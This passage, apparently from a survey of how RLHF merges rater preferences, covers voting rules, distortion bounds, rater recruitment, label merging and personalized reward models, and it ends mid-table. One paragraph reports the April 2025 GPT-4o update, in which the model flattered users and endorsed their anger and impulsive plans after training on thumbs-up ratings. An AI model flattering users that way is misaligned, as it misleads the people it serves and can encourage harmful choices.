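Aouad and colleagues avoid collecting extra labels by assuming that raters' utilities are symmetric around the average, so that a deviation in one direction is as common as an equal deviation in the other. If two responses have the same average utility, the deviations cancel and the vote splits evenly. If one has a higher average, every rater's chance of picking it rises, and it gets more than half the votes. Under symmetry, the majority therefore chooses the response with the higher average utility in each pair.

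Pooled training can still go wrong under symmetry, because it fits one set of scores to the size of every vote share. The sign estimator uses only which response won. It replaces the logistic loss with a count of mistakes, where a mistake is any comparison in which the losing response has the higher score, however large the gap. If every response can have any score, minimising this count is the same as applying the Kemeny rule from the previous section. In the example with five raters and three responses, the sign estimator ranks them A, B, C, whereas pooled training puts B first.

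A network can't be trained by gradient descent on the number of mistakes, because a small change in the scores usually leaves that number unchanged. Aouad and colleagues replace the count with a smooth curve that they make steeper during training. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, they prove that the error in the direction of the weights shrinks in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes about eight times as many comparisons. Methods without the symmetry assumption get much worse as the number of features grows.

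In the chatbot example, this method would also choose B, because it follows the 58.5% vote. Preferences are far from symmetric around the average, with 80% of raters deviating toward B by 2.2 and 20% toward A by 8.8. The symmetric case covers the bell-curve models of taste that economists commonly use, but it excludes cases like the college chatbot, where low-income students are a small group with a large stake.

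The method did better than pooled training even though the experiments did not satisfy the symmetry assumption. Aouad and colleagues used 200 simulated personas, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini a summary of each persona's answers and recorded the probability that the persona would prefer each response in 43,834 pairs. They then fitted a vector of feature weights to each persona. The target was the average of these vectors.

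With 200,000 comparisons, the learned weights were about 63° from the target with pooled training and 41° with the sign estimator, where 0° would be a perfect match. The learned reward and the target disagreed on about 12% of pairs with pooled training and 8% with the sign estimator. The sign estimator also beat a method that sorts raters into two, three or five groups and fits a reward to each, although that method uses data on which rater made each comparison.

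These results are encouraging for a hard estimation problem, but the ground truth comes from a language model. GPT-4o-mini's uncertainty about what a persona would choose sets the unit of utility, and that uncertainty need not match how consistently the real person chooses. If the model is more certain about some kinds of people than others, the target average gives more weight to the people it is more certain about.

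### The worst case

When a developer cannot identify the best response, they can still ask how bad the chosen one might be. Social choice theorists measure this with distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility that a rule obtains from limited information. A rule with a distortion of 1 always finds the best option, while a rule with a distortion of 3 can obtain as little as a third of the best average.

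In Gölz and colleagues' definition of distortion for reward learning, each rater's utilities lie between 0 and 1. A rater whose utilities for two responses differ by d picks the better one with probability σ(β × d), where β is the same for everyone and a larger β means less noise. A method's distortion is the largest ratio over all possible populations, assuming unlimited comparisons.

The chatbot example fits this definition with β = 10, if each group assigns 0 to the response it likes less. The majority values B at 0.1 and the minority values A at 1, so the averages are 0.2 for A and 0.08 for B. Pooled training chooses B, whose average is 40% of A's.

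Gölz and colleagues prove that if each rater gives one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

D = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many responses. For large β this is about β/2. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, pooled training always puts the policy on the Borda winner, and its distortion is at most D². It is strictly worse than D with three or more responses, and grows at least as fast as β. A method called Nash learning, which a later section covers, achieves D itself.

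| β | Chance that a rater with the largest possible gap chooses accordingly | Best possible guarantee, D | Upper limit for pooled training, D² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Borda count's guarantee improves when raters are noisier. When even the strongest preference wins only 73% of comparisons, no rater comes close to the flat part of the curve relating strength of preference to the probability of a vote, so vote shares track average utility closely. With perfectly consistent raters, Borda count has no finite guarantee in this setting.

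The proof of the lower limit uses a population much like the chatbot's users. A minority values one special response at 1 and all others at 0. Everyone else values the special response at 0 and the others at some small amount. Gölz and colleagues choose the size of the minority so that raters split evenly on every pair of responses. With β = 10 and a small amount of 0.1, the minority is 31.6% of raters, and the special response averages 0.316 against 0.068 for each of the others. Because every comparison splits evenly, a rule can only guess which response is special. With many responses, it will almost always guess wrong, and the special response's average value will be about 4.6 times that of the one it picks. This factor approaches 5 as the small amount shrinks toward zero.

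Real training keeps the policy near the starting model. Under that constraint, the bound for pooled training fails, and the worst-case loss grows exponentially with β. To illustrate the construction that Gölz and colleagues use, again let β = 10. Out of every 1,000 raters, 999 value response K at 0.1, L at 0 and M at 1, and one values L at 1 and both K and M at 0. Suppose the developer's comparisons contain M thousands of times as often as K or L, but the starting model almost never gives M, and the penalty is too strong for training to change that. The policy can therefore choose only between K and L, and K's average utility is about 100 times as high as L's.

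Pooled training scores L above K. Their scores depend almost entirely on their comparisons with M, which both nearly always lose. K wins 0.06% of these comparisons, while L wins 0.10% because the single dissenting rater always picks it. In a direct comparison, 73% of raters would choose K over L, but there are too few such comparisons to affect the fit. One set of scores cannot match all three vote shares, so training gives a poor fit to the pair that appears least often. Here that pair is K and L, the only two the policy has to choose between.

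A developer probably wouldn't collect data this lopsided on purpose, but many near-duplicates of M would have the same effect. Raters normally compare responses from a model close to the starting one. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad pooled training can be when the responses come from exactly the starting model. For that case they have only the weaker lower limit, which grows like β.

Because the ratios divide one average by another, they make sense only if people share both a common unit and the same meaning of 0. A range of 0 to 1 also limits how much any one person can have at stake. In the college example, a student who would miss out on a degree could not count for more than 1. Developers also rarely measure β, which is a property of the raters.

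### Getting more from each rater

All of these limits apply when each person makes only one comparison, and a developer can learn more from a second comparison by the same person. Halpern and colleagues give the example of a response worth 2 to everyone and another worth 3 to half the raters and 1 to the other half. The totals are equal, but the Nash product is higher for the first response. With one comparison per rater, a developer cannot distinguish this population from one that is indifferent between the two responses, since both split evenly. If raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, however, an indifferent rater gives the same answer twice 50% of the time, while a rater with a gap of 1 does so about 61% of the time.

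Halpern and colleagues report two results showing that, in linear models of preference and under mild conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to recover the whole distribution of rater types. A developer could then choose any welfare function, including one that favors the worst off. The paper also cites a finding that, under suitable assumptions, asking raters to pick the best of three responses instead of the better of two is enough to recover essentially everything. That one choice combines two judgments by the same person. These results concern what unlimited data could reveal, so they leave open how many raters a real project would need.

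A developer could also ask for strength directly, with labels such as "slightly better" and "much better". Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) note in *ResponseRank* that such labels take raters more effort and depend on how well they can judge their own certainty. One person's "much better" may also be another's "slightly better", so adding up the labels still requires comparing how strongly different people prefer things. Graded labels also give raters a reason to exaggerate. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that counting only the direction of each vote removes that incentive, but it also removes the information about strength.

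Response times avoid the extra question. People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference, but they also differ in reading speed, and some texts take longer to read. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore compare times only within one rater's work, or within another group of similar comparisons. Their method, ResponseRank, sorts a rater's comparisons from fastest to slowest and fits reward gaps that decrease in the same order. For two comparisons with reward gaps d₁ (the faster) and d₂, each measured from the losing response to the winning one, training maximises

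[e^(d₁) / (e^(d₁) + e^(d₂) + 1)] × [e^(d₂) / (e^(d₂) + 1)].

The 1 in each denominator stands for a fixed reference with a gap of zero. Including it pushes both gaps to be positive, so that the winning response in each comparison scores higher. With only one comparison in the list, the formula reduces to e^d / (e^d + 1), which is the Bradley–Terry model.

In tests on artificial data with simulated response times, ResponseRank needed 61–83% as much data as ordinary training to reach the same performance. Randomly shuffling the times removed this advantage, so it came from the times themselves. The language-model experiments used agreement among annotators, not response times, as the signal of preference strength.

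ResponseRank sorts each rater's choices separately, without comparing the strength of the preferences behind Ann's and Bob's quick choices. Each rater's fastest choice tops a list, even if that rater cares little about any of the questions. The method also fits one reward for everyone. It can better estimate the size of the gaps in that reward, but it does not determine how to weigh the minority's 10 against the majority's 1.

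### Answers without a preference behind them

Measuring strength of preference by consistency assumes that inconsistent answers come from weak preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that this holds for many ratings. They accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts may mildly prefer A, and that training on such answers can be reasonable. But a person with no opinion could also pick A 75% of the time by tending to choose whichever response appears first or sounds more confident. A model that explains choices by utility plus noise assigns the same utility gap in each case.

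Behavioral scientists have found plenty of evidence that people give answers that don't reflect stable preferences. The distribution of answers shifts considerably when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option, and people form views on the spot from whatever is salient. In experiments from 1971, people chose one option over another but then gave the other a higher numerical rating. People also judge the same treatment differently when it is described as having a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% mortality rate. If a change of wording reverses a preference, a reward model has no stable direction or strength to learn.

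Ghafouri and colleagues divide ratings into four kinds. They suggest dropping or downweighting answers with no preference behind them, improving the questions when people construct their preferences as they answer, and repairing the task or screening the raters when the rating task itself distorts the answers. They would aggregate only the remaining answers, which reflect real preferences. To sort ratings this way, developers would need to repeat questions in later sessions, vary their wording and randomise the order of the responses. Standard datasets are seldom collected this way.

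They found that inconsistency systematically pushed ratings in a particular direction in PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets with ratings from many people. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed many majority verdicts on harm, as noted in the first section, and moved the average rating by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Errors that cancel out would not produce shifts this large, so collecting more ratings of the same kind would not correct the bias.

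The result does not show that the verdicts after removal are the right ones. Dropping inconsistent raters gives the remaining people more influence, as the choice-noise unit already does to a lesser degree. If people who find the questions hard, or who see merit on both sides, are more likely to contradict themselves, the procedure removes them along with the careless. Consistent raters may also be answering different questions. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Both could pass every repeat test, but a developer would be wrong to read their disagreement as a difference in how much they value the same thing.

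## Whose ratings are collected and how they are merged

Developers make several choices that weight people's views before anyone fits a reward model. They choose the instructions, which partly determine whether raters answer the same question. They also decide whom to hire, how many comparisons each person supplies, and what to do when people judge the same pair differently. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, treat labeling as a collective decision. They point out that people who never label anything may still have views on where labels come from and how far to trust each source.

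### Who gets hired

OpenAI recruited InstructGPT's contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. Ouyang and colleagues tested whether applicants flagged the same text as sensitive and ranked answers in the same order as the researchers did, and how well they answered sensitive prompts themselves. The researchers wanted raters who understood the concerns of different groups but could not legally hire by demographic criteria, so they asked applicants for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognize sensitive speech.

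The cutoff for agreement with the researchers was about 75%, applied flexibly. Even a mild test like this can change the pool a lot. Suppose half of the applicants match the researchers on 80% of comparisons, and the other half, whose tastes differ a little more, match them on 70%. With 100 comparisons and a strict cutoff of 75, about 91% of the first group and 16% of the second pass, so the hired pool is split 85–15 instead of 50–50.

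Nineteen of the contractors answered a demographic survey. About three quarters were under 35 and none were 65 or older. The largest nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, whom the company had admitted from a waitlist that began with its own employees. More than 96% of the data was in English.

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic began with highly rated American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They kept the workers who wrote the most sophisticated and varied conversations, conjecturing that good writers would also be good judges of answers. They had also tried workers from other countries, but judged that data considerably worse after spot checks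 that they acknowledge were not systematic.

A project can also let anyone join. More than 13,000 volunteers contributed to the open dataset described in *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf et al., 2023). Of the 270 who answered a survey, 89.1% identified as male, and the median age was 26. The survey went out on the project's Discord channel, so it probably over-represents the most active members. Spanish became the second most common language in the data because well-known figures in Spanish-language machine learning publicized the project.

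### How much each person supplies

Pooled training counts every comparison equally, so a rater's weight is their share of the comparisons. A common measure of concentration is

effective number of raters = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²),

where sᵢ is rater i's share. If everyone supplies the same amount, it equals the actual number of raters.

Nakano and colleagues (2021) hired 56 contractors for *WebGPT*, an OpenAI system that answers questions by searching the web, and the five most active supplied about half of the data. The effective number of contractors was therefore at most about 18, reached only if the top five contributed equally and so did the other 51. At Anthropic, about 20 people produced about 80% of the data early in the project, so the effective number was at most 31, however many others shared the rest. OpenAssistant's much larger pool had the same problem, and Köpf and colleagues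 warn that the values of its heaviest contributors are probably over-represented.

Ouyang and colleagues kept their pool of raters small so that they could talk regularly with people who were doing the work full-time. A developer who records who made each comparison can still equalize raters' influence by multiplying each comparison's loss by 1/nᵢ, where nᵢ is the number of comparisons rater i supplied. This adds noise, because the few answers from an occasional rater then count for as much as the thousands from a regular one.

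### What the instructions ask for

Changing the instructions can reverse a rater's label even when the rater's preferences stay the same. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness first when labeling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A careful rater could therefore choose a dangerous but useful answer in one stage and reject it in the other. The instructions also asked raters to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, which Ouyang and colleagues suspect is one reason InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions.

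Bai and colleagues mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that a variety of views would be worth more than careful checking. They did tell workers that lying isn't helpful, but workers still often preferred answers with web links that did not work.

In *Safe RLHF* (2023), raters agreed more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately than when they gave one overall preference. The table shows the agreement rates from that experiment and from the projects above.

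| Project | Whose judgments were compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Nakano and colleagues | Raters with one another | 73% |
| Nakano and colleagues | Raters with researchers | 74% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Screened raters with one another | 73% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Unscreened raters with one another | 77% |
| Bai and colleagues | Raters with researchers | 63% |
| *Safe RLHF* | Raters giving one overall preference | 62% |
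| *Safe RLHF* | Raters judging helpfulness only | 69% |
| *Safe RLHF* | Raters judging safety only | 67% |

These rates are only roughly comparable. The projects used different prompts, and Nakano and colleagues, for instance, counted half an agreement when one rater was neutral and the other had a preference. The InstructGPT figures do suggest that screening raters for agreement with the researchers doesn't necessarily make them agree more with one another.

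When raters judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, developers have to combine the two sets of judgments. Bai and colleagues trained one reward model on about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons, so the mix of data determined how the two traded off. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta instead collected about 1.4 million comparisons for its chatbot under separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety, and trained a reward model for each. During policy training, Meta used the safety score if the prompt was tagged as risky or the score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. Helpfulness therefore could not offset a low safety score. However, the 0.15 threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe responses in Meta's test set.

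Meta also left out any comparison in which the rater preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, because it assumed people would find the safer response better.

Meta trained the Llama 2 reward models on public preference datasets as well as its own. More than two thirds of the public comparisons came from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, so its users' votes influenced the training of a general chatbot.

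### What newer documentation discloses

Commercial chatbot companies have disclosed less about raters in recent documents. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, from August 2025, lists human trainers among the sources of its training data but does not describe them. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, briefly covers crowd workers' pay and working conditions but does not give the size of the pool or an agreement rate.

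The open dataset *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), from the chip company Nvidia, used raters from Scale AI for general, science and coding prompts and from Translated for prompts in languages other than English. Three to five people judged each pair of responses, and the responses came from 17 models.

Some of the raters are now language models. For the reward models described in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the developers gave language models their human raters' guideline and up to eight labeled example pairs. The language models included Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and several Llama models. The companies that built these models had already trained them on preferences from their own raters, so the Skywork labels may indirectly reflect some of those raters' tastes.

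On a random sample of 300 pairs, *TaP* (2025) reports that human raters agreed with one another nearly 80% of the time and language models more than 90% of the time. Agreement between people and models was close to 80% in some cases and as high as 90.33% in others. The paper takes this as a sign that model labels reliably reflect human preferences. But high agreement between models is also what one would expect if they reproduced only the majority's preferences. Suppose 20% of people prefer the less popular answer to every prompt. Models that always chose the popular answer would agree with one another every time and with a random person 80% of the time, but their labels would leave out the views of the 20%.

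### Merging several judgments of one pair

Most InstructGPT comparisons had a single rater, so there was nothing to merge. Even then, a developer can weight answers by discarding some of them. Ouyang and colleagues dropped ties. Bai and colleagues asked how strong each preference was, dropped the weakest level, and weighted the rest equally. Dropping weak answers is a crude way to let strength of preference count. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer B, 40 of them only at the weakest level, and the remaining 40 raters prefer A more strongly. A reward model trained on all the answers scores B higher by ln 1.5, or 0.41. Without the weak answers, the vote is 40 to 20 for A, and the model scores A higher by ln 2, or 0.69.

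Meta kept the weak answers and put the strength into the loss. Raters chose one of four levels, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better/unsure", and each level had a margin m, which was larger for stronger preferences:

loss = ln(1 + exp(−(r(w) − r(l) − m))),

where w is the winner and l the loser. The model therefore has to put a strongly preferred response further ahead to reach the same loss. This improved the accuracy of the helpfulness reward model, mainly on pairs with a clear difference. Llama 3 used similar levels, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) adds a step in which raters could edit the response they preferred. The edited version then ranked above both originals, so a rater could put a new candidate on the ballot as well as vote.

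Margins give a minority with strong preferences only limited extra influence. In the chatbot example, the fitted gap without margins is 1.39 in favor of the majority's choice, B. If the majority's answers get a margin of zero and the minority's get an enormous one, the gap falls only to ln 3, or about 1.10, and B still scores higher. This is because the logistic loss limits how hard one comparison can pull on the scores. At a gap of 1.39, each minority comparison already pulls with 80% of its maximum force, so a margin can increase that force by at most a quarter.

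When a pair of responses has several ratings, the rule for merging them can determine which response is preferred. Suppose five raters compare responses A and B and give the scores +1, +1, +2, −3 and −3, where positive numbers favor B. Counting each rater as a separate comparison gives B a 3–2 lead, but averaging the scores gives −0.4, which favors A. Nvidia's procedure for HelpSteer3 keeps the three scores that agree most with one another, here +1, +1 and +2, which all favor B.

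The same procedure removes a pair if even the three closest scores differ by more than two points, because its developers think that such a pair is too subjective or that raters missed something important. It also removes pairs that any rater marked as having no valid response. These filters probably remove many mistakes, but they also remove the questions on which people disagree most sharply. The reward model will still score answers to those questions, extrapolating from pairs on which raters agreed.

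OpenAssistant used a variant of ranked pairs, a voting rule Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987, to merge its volunteers' rankings. The rule sorts the pairwise contests by the size of the majority, largest first, and accepts each result in turn unless it contradicts those already accepted. If 70% prefer x to y, 65% prefer y to z and 60% prefer z to x, the rule accepts the first two results, rejects the third, and returns the ranking x, y, z.

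In the five-rater example, ranked pairs accepts B over C by 5–0, then A over B and A over C by 3–2 each, which gives the order A, B, C. Pooled training puts B first. OpenAssistant's use of ranked pairs to process its data therefore changed what a reward model trained on that data would learn, even though the loss function was standard.

### Majority labels and the Copeland rule

The simplest way to merge labels is a majority vote on each pair. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) shows that standard training then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by their number of majority wins.

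The proof follows the one for Borda count. With majority labels, the share of raters who prefer y to z becomes 1 if y wins the vote and 0 if it loses. The first-order condition is then

sum over rivals z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = number of rivals that y beats in a majority vote.

By the same argument as before, a response with more majority wins has a higher score. In the five-rater example, A wins two contests, B wins one and C wins none, so the ranking is A, B, C.

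If each rater has a complete ranking and every response can have any score, the modified training has four properties that social choice theorists value:

- If every rater prefers one response to another, it gets the higher score.
- A response that more than half of raters rank first comes first.
- A Condorcet winner comes first.
- If some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the scores produce it.

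Standard pooled training guarantees only the unanimity property, which requires that if everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher score. This guarantee depends on the model being free to give each response any score. Ge and colleagues proved that when rewards are linear, no rule based only on majority verdicts can guarantee unanimity.

Xiao and colleagues also use this result to explain why RLHF works well in practice even though Borda count fails these tests. If exactly one person labels each pair, every vote share is 0 or 1, and ordinary training is the same as training on majority labels, so it always ranks a Condorcet winner first. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites the result in that form.

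The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the "majority" on each pair is one person's choice. If a developer asks one randomly chosen rater about each pair in the five-rater example, drawn separately for each pair, A wins both of its contests only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time, even though most raters prefer it to each alternative. B wins both of its contests 40% of the time. In the remaining 24%, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so all three get the same score. Training recovers the winner in the labels it gets, but that winner is often not A. If one rater ranks all three responses, as in InstructGPT, A comes first 60% of the time.

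A real reward model also learns from many prompts at once. If it is trained on hundreds of similar prompts with one label each and cannot distinguish them, their combined labels give roughly the same vote shares as hundreds of labels on one prompt, and the fit moves back toward Borda count. Xiao and colleagues call RLHF's good behavior on these tests largely incidental, a side effect of the cost of labels.

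Majority labels omit the size of each majority. In the five-rater example, the 3–2 vote for A over B and the 5–0 vote for B over C produce the same label. No label ranks another response above A, so A's score would rise without limit unless the developer added a penalty. With a penalty of 0.01 times the sum of squared scores, A leads B by about 2.9 and B leads C by the same amount. The model then predicts that 95% of raters prefer A to B, although only 60% do. If the starting model is equally likely to give each response and the policy's own penalty is λ = 1, the trained policy gives A 94% of the time.

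Xiao and colleagues consider this unfair to the other two raters. They propose that when three people prefer one response and two prefer another, the policy should give the first 60% of the time and the second 40%. Their preference matching axiom requires this whenever some distribution over responses has the same odds as the votes on every pair. They prove that such a distribution exists exactly when a single set of Bradley–Terry scores fits all the votes. Ordinary pooled training satisfies the axiom, at least until the policy sharpens the scores, but training on majority labels doesn't because those labels omit the vote margin.

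Whether that loss matters depends on the kind of disagreement. If the minority's votes are mistakes, majority labels remove them, and a 95% prediction may be closer to the truth than a 60% one. If raters' tastes are spread symmetrically around the average, the majority's choice has the higher average utility, as Aouad and colleagues showed. But in the chatbot example, majority labels show a unanimous preference for B and leave out the preferences of the 20% of users with the most at stake.

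The Copeland rule can also produce ties. If one third of raters rank three responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, each response wins one pairwise contest and all three tie. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that such ties are common and that another rule is needed to break them. It also likens reward-based RLHF in general to finding Copeland winners. This comparison holds when each pair has a majority label or a single label, but not when training pools divided votes.

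### Datasets that record who rated

Whichever rule they use to merge ratings, researchers can't tell whom the result serves badly unless the data include information about the raters. Kirk and colleagues collected this information for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) from 1,500 people in 75 countries, including samples that match the census in the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants filled in a survey about themselves and what they wanted from an AI system. They then held about 8,000 conversations, many about values or controversial topics, with 21 language models and rated the competing responses from 1 to 100.

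Because every rating is linked to a person, a researcher can merge the ratings under different rules, such as adding up raw scores or rescaling each person's scores first. The ranking of the 21 models changed depending on which group's ratings the researchers counted, and Kirk and colleagues conclude that it matters which people set the norms for AI systems. The group that a pooled reward fails depends on who is in the pool and what the conversation is about. Even a perfectly representative pool does not protect a minority, since the college chatbot's low-income students would still be outvoted on the Pell Grant.

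The responses shown to raters also limit which preferences can be collected. For *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta surveyed representative samples in five countries, 15,000 people in all, and found that people's preferences varied much more than the responses of 21 leading models. If all the candidate responses express similar values, raters who hold other values cannot choose a response that reflects them, and their choices reveal only small differences of style. The researchers showed that the usual methods of collecting comparisons therefore could not capture differences along two well-known dimensions of global values.

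To fix this, they prompted the model to produce a set of deliberately different responses. Methods that learn varied preferences then performed significantly better. The team used this technique to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of almost 200,000 comparisons in several languages from people in the five countries. People with unusual values can now find a response they like when they give their ratings, but a developer who fits one reward to the whole dataset would still merge their choices with everyone else's.

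### Feedback from users

Users have a stake in the answer that paid raters lack. *Users as Annotators* (2025) adds that users often know more about the topic, since they wrote the prompt. Chatbots collect users' judgments by sometimes showing two responses and asking which is better. But a company cannot train or supervise users as it can contractors, and many users will click without reading.

*Users as Annotators* uses each user's past choices to estimate how reliable they are. It takes the two responses from different models, because if one model is usually better, an attentive user will pick it more often than chance. Choices between two responses from the same model would not show this. However, a user with unusual tastes may also fail to pick the generally preferred model, and would then look careless.

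On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which the company published in May, explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI judged that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback can favor agreeable answers.

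OpenAI used a weighted combination of several reward signals and did not publish the weights. The thumbs ratings came only from users who chose to click, and those who clicked often had more influence. An offline evaluation and a trial with a small number of users both looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results from users, a decision it later called a mistake.

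### Public input on written principles

Developers can also ask the public what rules a model should follow, instead of asking them to rate its answers. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit research organization, invited about 1,000 American adults to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. They used Polis, an online platform for large-scale deliberation. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) describe the process in *Collective Constitutional AI*.

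Polis sorts participants into groups according to how they voted, and this vote produced two. The researchers then chose statements by group-aware consensus, which estimates the chance that a member of each group agrees with a statement and multiplies the results:

consensus = product over groups g of (agreeing votes in g + 1) / (all votes in g + 2).

The added 1 and 2 keep a statement with very few votes from reaching an extreme score. Suppose one group contains 80% of participants and the other 20%. If 97% of the large group and 60% of the small one support a statement, it has nearly 90% support overall, but its consensus score is only about 0.58. A statement with 85% support in both groups scores about 0.72 and ranks higher. Like the Nash product, this rule penalizes a result that leaves one side far behind, and it gives a small group as much influence as a large one.

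The researchers merged similar statements, rewrote them as instructions and trained a model on them with Constitutional AI. This model showed less bias on nine social dimensions than one trained on principles written by Anthropic's staff, and it performed equally well in language and mathematics. The group-aware rule determined only which principles were included. In Anthropic's original version of Constitutional AI, the judging model applies one randomly drawn principle to each comparison. Each principle then takes the place of a rater, and training on the pooled verdicts again ranks responses by Borda count.

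For *Collective alignment* (August 2025), OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible responses to sensitive prompts. It compared their rankings with what the Model Spec, its existing document on how its models should behave, would favor. The two mostly agreed. OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec, and its staff adopted some and rejected or postponed others. Participants' rankings determined which changes the staff considered, but no voting rule required OpenAI to adopt them.

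## Fitting a reward for each person or group and combining them

Datasets such as PRISM and Community Alignment record who made each comparison, so a developer can fit a separate reward to each person's choices and then choose a rule for combining the rewards instead of accepting the one built into the logistic loss. But each rater supplies few comparisons, and each fitted reward has its own unit and zero point.

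### Learning one person's reward from few comparisons

A reward model with thousands of adjustable numbers cannot learn one person's tastes from fifty comparisons. The usual remedy is for everyone to share most of the model. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, begin with an existing language model that turns a prompt and response into a long list of numbers. They learn a function that compresses this list into a few features, the same for everyone, and give each person i a private weight for each feature:

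r_i(y) = θ_i1 ψ_1(y) + … + θ_ik ψ_k(y),

where ψ_1(y) to ψ_k(y) are the features of response y and θ_i1 to θ_ik are the person's weights. Suppose the long list has 4,096 numbers, and there are 16 features and 1,000 raters. If the compression is linear, the developer has to estimate about 82,000 numbers. Separate linear rewards on the long list would take 4.1 million.

Park and colleagues prove an upper limit on how far a policy trained on a person's estimated reward falls short of the best policy for that person. One part of the limit shrinks as the total number of comparisons grows, and another shrinks only as that person makes more comparisons. They also prove that no method can guarantee a shortfall below some multiple of √(k/n), where k is the number of shared features and n is the number of comparisons the person made. More raters therefore improve the shared features, but halving the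 rest of the error takes four times as many comparisons from that person. The upper limit also requires raters to disagree, with weights that spread over all k features. If everyone had the same weights, their comparisons would reveal only one combination of the features.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also assume that a reward is a weighted sum of features, as does the 2026 reward features method of André Barreto and others, which they cite. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' tests, the quality of individual estimates varied. For Community Alignment, they fixed 15 features in advance and fitted each rater's weights to about 57 comparisons. The fitted rewards predicted 74.5% of held-out choices. For trolley problems, with 69 comparisons per person and 20 features, accuracy was 60.1%. The average logistic loss on the held-out trolley choices was 1.005, worse than the 0.693 from giving both options equal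 probability, so the fitted rewards often gave high probability to the wrong choice. For kidney allocation, with 480 comparisons per person and five features, accuracy was 87.8%. People in that dataset contradicted themselves on 6.9% of repeated questions, which limits any model of them to about 93% accuracy on those questions.

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, infer a hidden variable z, a short list of numbers, for each user instead of fitting weights. An encoder network reads a few of one person's comparisons and outputs a probability distribution over z, and the reward model scores responses given z. Training makes the person's choices as probable as possible given z, subject to a KL penalty that grows as the encoder's distribution moves away from a fixed starting distribution. The penalty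 keeps the distribution from moving further than the comparisons justify.

The model needs no further training for a new user, because the encoder can use their answers directly. The spread of the distribution shows how uncertain the system still is about the user, so it can choose the questions that would reduce that uncertainty most. Poddar and colleagues report that their reward models beat earlier RLHF methods by 10–25% at predicting diverse users' preferences on language tasks. These include Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional preference learning, which estimates how much rewards vary across people but not the reward of a particular person.

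These methods need an identifier that links each person's comparisons, but not the person's age, nationality or politics. Poddar and colleagues contrast this with methods that take demographic or other personal information as input.

A developer can also sort raters into groups and fit one reward to each. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, alternate between assigning each rater to the group whose reward model makes that rater's choices most probable and refitting each model to its assigned raters. Suppose one model gives each of a rater's choices a probability of 0.7 and another gives each 0.5. After ten comparisons, the rater's choices are 1.4¹⁰ ≈ 29 times more probable under the first model. Assigning someone to a group therefore takes far fewer answers than estimating 15 weights, provided that the groups are distinct.

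In their test, GPT-4 simulated 60 raters, 30 from each of two groups with different tastes. The researchers set the number of groups to two, and the procedure had sorted all the raters correctly after four rounds. Park and colleagues' version also takes the number of groups as an input. They prove that choosing it involves a trade-off, since more groups fit their members better but leave fewer comparisons for learning each group's reward.

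### What the choice of unit and zero decides

Suppose the estimates are perfect. Person 1 values responses X, Y and Z at 10, 6 and 0, and person 2 values them at 0, 2 and 3. The table gives the winner and the scores of X, Y and Z under three welfare functions.

| Rule | Values as given | Each person scaled from 0 to 1 | 5 added to person 2's values | 10 added to person 2's values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
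| Sum | X (10, 8, 3) | Y (1, 1.27, 1) | X (15, 13, 8) | X (20, 18, 13) |
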